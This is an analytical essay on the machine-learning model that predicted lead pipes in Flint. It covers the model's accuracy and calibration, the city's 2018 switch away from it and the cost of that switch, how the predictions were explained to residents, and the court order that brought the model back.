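The paper also gives a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%, but these figures seem to be swapped. About 78% of excavated homes had hazardous lines, so missing 27% of those lines would lower overall accuracy to about 78%. If the model instead missed 3% of hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of safe ones, its accuracy would be 91.6%, and it would flag 81% of homes. Both numbers match the paper, whose introduction also reports that the model caught 97% of hazardous lines.

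Even so, about one in eight test homes the model classified as safe had a hazardous line. The test may also have been too easy, since a random split can put a test home next door to a training home. A follow-up paper, *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020), reports keeping whole neighbourhoods together to prevent this, but gives no separate accuracy figure.

The best-known estimate of the method's benefits comes from a simulation. Abernethy and colleagues estimated that the method would reduce the share of replacement visits that found safe pipes from 18.8% to 2% and save about $11 million over 18,000 replacements. The simulation used homes that the city had already excavated and ignored the time crews need to move between sites. The researchers also acknowledge that the model influenced the choice of homes for inspection more than for replacement, so it doesn't fully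 account for the city's early success.

### The year without the model

At the end of 2017, Flint hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, to run the programme. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprinted Atlantic article, reports the results before and after this change. The last row of the table uses a formula from Webb and colleagues, who assume that a replacement costs $5,000 and an excavation that finds copper costs $3,000.

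| | 2016–2017 | 2018, to mid-December |
|---|---|---|
| Homes checked | 8,833 | 10,531 |
| Hazardous lines found | 6,228 | 1,567 |
| Share of checks that found one | 71% | 15% |
| Estimated cost per hazardous line | $6,300 | $22,200 |

Dropping the model explains only part of this decline, because the earlier team had already worked through many of the worst areas. According to the City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone*, crews eventually excavated about 31,930 addresses and replaced 11,600 lines. As a rough comparison, subtracting the work done by the end of 2017 leaves about 5,400 hazardous lines among 23,100 addresses.

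Even perfect predictions could therefore have found hazardous lines in only about 51% of 10,531 excavations. But picking addresses at random should have found them in about 23%, and AECOM's crews managed 15%. (Counting another 1,380 lines that the city disconnected instead of replacing would raise both benchmarks.)

The crews did worse than chance because they concentrated on the wrong areas. From January to August 2018, they dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 4% of them. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most remaining lead, they dug at only 163 homes and found it at 96%.

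AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, told the magazine that the company had only a "heat map" of the predictions. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, said the researchers had offered a database with a probability for every address. According to a court declaration, Schwartz sent Wong five emails between January and May 2018 and got no reply.

City officials also had political reasons to use a different rule. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward, and Wong said officials did not want to have to explain to a councillor why a district had none. In mid-2018, crews found lead in some lines that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes. Weaver stopped the hydrovac inspections and ordered full excavations at every house in the areas where officials thought there might be lead.

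Weaver was right that a full excavation identifies a pipe with certainty and a prediction does not. But most of the people who gained that certainty had copper pipes, while people with lead pipes waited longer.

### What the extra digging revealed

AECOM's excavations provided a useful test of the model's predictions. Crews that always follow a model rarely dig where it predicts copper, so they learn little about the model's mistakes there. Webb and colleagues compared predictions made before 2018 with the 2018 results in the most excavated precincts and in those with the highest predicted risk.

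| Precinct | Excavations in 2018 | Predicted share hazardous | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |
| 39 | 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 27 | 6 | 91% | 100% |

(Ten excavations can't produce a share of 87%, so at least one figure for precinct 39 is wrong.)

The model clearly separated high-risk precincts from low-risk ones, but it was not well calibrated. In the first five precincts, it predicted about 302 hazardous lines and crews found about 133. In the last three, it predicted about 63 and crews found about 73. Pulling precinct estimates towards the citywide pattern could cause errors in both directions, and training on homes chosen for their risk could add to the overestimates. The excavated blocks may also have differed from the rest of their precincts. Abernethy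 and colleagues had described the model's probabilities as well calibrated, but they did not publish the figures.

Poor calibration matters much more when a city is setting a budget than when it is only deciding which homes to dig first, because a poorly calibrated model can still rank homes correctly. In November 2016 the researchers estimated that Flint needed between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements, but the city eventually replaced or disconnected about 13,000 lines. The estimate was probably far too high, although vacant homes make the comparison inexact. In a court filing around the end of 2018, Schwartz estimated that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. The city went on to replace or disconnect about 5,200, which is within that range.

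### Explaining a skipped house

Abernethy and colleagues ranked the model's variables by how often the trees split on them. A home's age, value and location ranked highest. This measure favours variables with many possible cut points, which all three have, but the ranking also fits what people knew about when and where Flint installed lead pipes. As in Philadelphia, a plausible ranking was not evidence that the predictions were accurate. The researchers explicitly avoided causal claims.

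*Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019), a fact sheet from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, gave residents the same three reasons. It explains that the method uses characteristics "such as age, value, and location".

Those reasons can explain why crews went to one part of the city first. They are much less helpful in explaining why a crew dug at one house and not the one next door, because neighbouring houses often have similar ages and values. Weaver recalled residents complaining, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine". To answer them, the city would have needed an explanation for each house, which neither the paper nor the fact sheet provides.

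An explanation of the prediction for a particular home still wouldn't have let its residents check whether the prediction was right. They could look at the private part of the line where it entered the basement, but the public part was under the street. Of the 3,716 homes in the researchers' comparison with copper on the private part, 2,203 had lead on the public part.

Wong thought residents would never accept being told to trust a computer model. They had reason to be wary, since officials had dismissed their complaints about the water. But some residents wanted the model back. Water Online (2019) quotes Arthur Woodson telling the city council that officials "should've been using the model".

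Excavation results give residents a better reason to trust the model than a list of its variables does. If the city reports that crews found lead pipes at 90 of the last 100 high-ranked homes they checked, residents can understand that without knowing how boosted trees work. To justify leaving other homes until later, the city should also report what crews found at a random sample of low-ranked homes.

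### The court brings the model back

NRDC and local groups sued over Flint's water in 2016 and reached a settlement the next year. In February 2019 the parties agreed to use the model again. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* describes a priority list of up to 5,200 addresses that the city had to finish, with limited exceptions, before digging anywhere else.

Webb and colleagues report that the share of excavations that found hazardous lines then rose nearly to its level before 2018. The recovery is stronger evidence for the model than the earlier fall, because fewer hazardous lines were left to find. The rate was lower over the longer period from March 2019 to October 2020, when totals from NRDC and the court imply that crews found hazardous lines in about a third of some 5,100 excavations. The rate normally declines as crews move down a ranked list.

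By then the settlement covered all of the estimated 28,400 eligible homes. This made it easier to justify skipping a house with a low probability, since it would still be excavated later.

The city refused to dig at most of the 180 homes in two neighbourhoods because it believed the homes dated from the 1990s or later and had copper lines. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of them, and three of eight earlier excavations there had found one. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) required the city to dig wherever residents agreed. Under the settlement, only excavation could establish what a line was made of. The judge wrote that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority".

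### A known remedy

Flint used the model only to decide where to look for lead pipes. Once a crew found a lead line, the remedy was to replace it, whichever features had produced the prediction, so nobody needed to know whether a home's low value had any effect on its pipes. By contrast, an engineer who uses FHWA's factors to find a dangerous road still has to work out which treatment would make it safer.

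Digging could show whether a pipe was lead, but not how much replacing it would improve the water. Flint's water has met lead standards since July 2016, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026), a statement from Michigan's environment department. By then the city had gone back to Detroit's water system, but crews had replaced only a few dozen lines, so replacements can't explain most of that early improvement. The reason to replace lead pipes is that they can contaminate the water again if corrosion control fails.

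Crews removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, in an effort that cost roughly $140 million. About 59% of the excavated addresses had copper throughout. Because the city eventually checked almost every address, the model's lasting contribution was that some people had their lead pipes removed sooner.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that state law requires the removal of all lead service lines and that about 2,500 Flint households had still refused an excavation or not responded. A prediction could not prove those homes were safe. The city eventually disconnected properties whose owners refused access or could not be found. According to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026), it is unclear how many lost water service this way, and anyone who wants it restored must pay for the inspection and any replacement.
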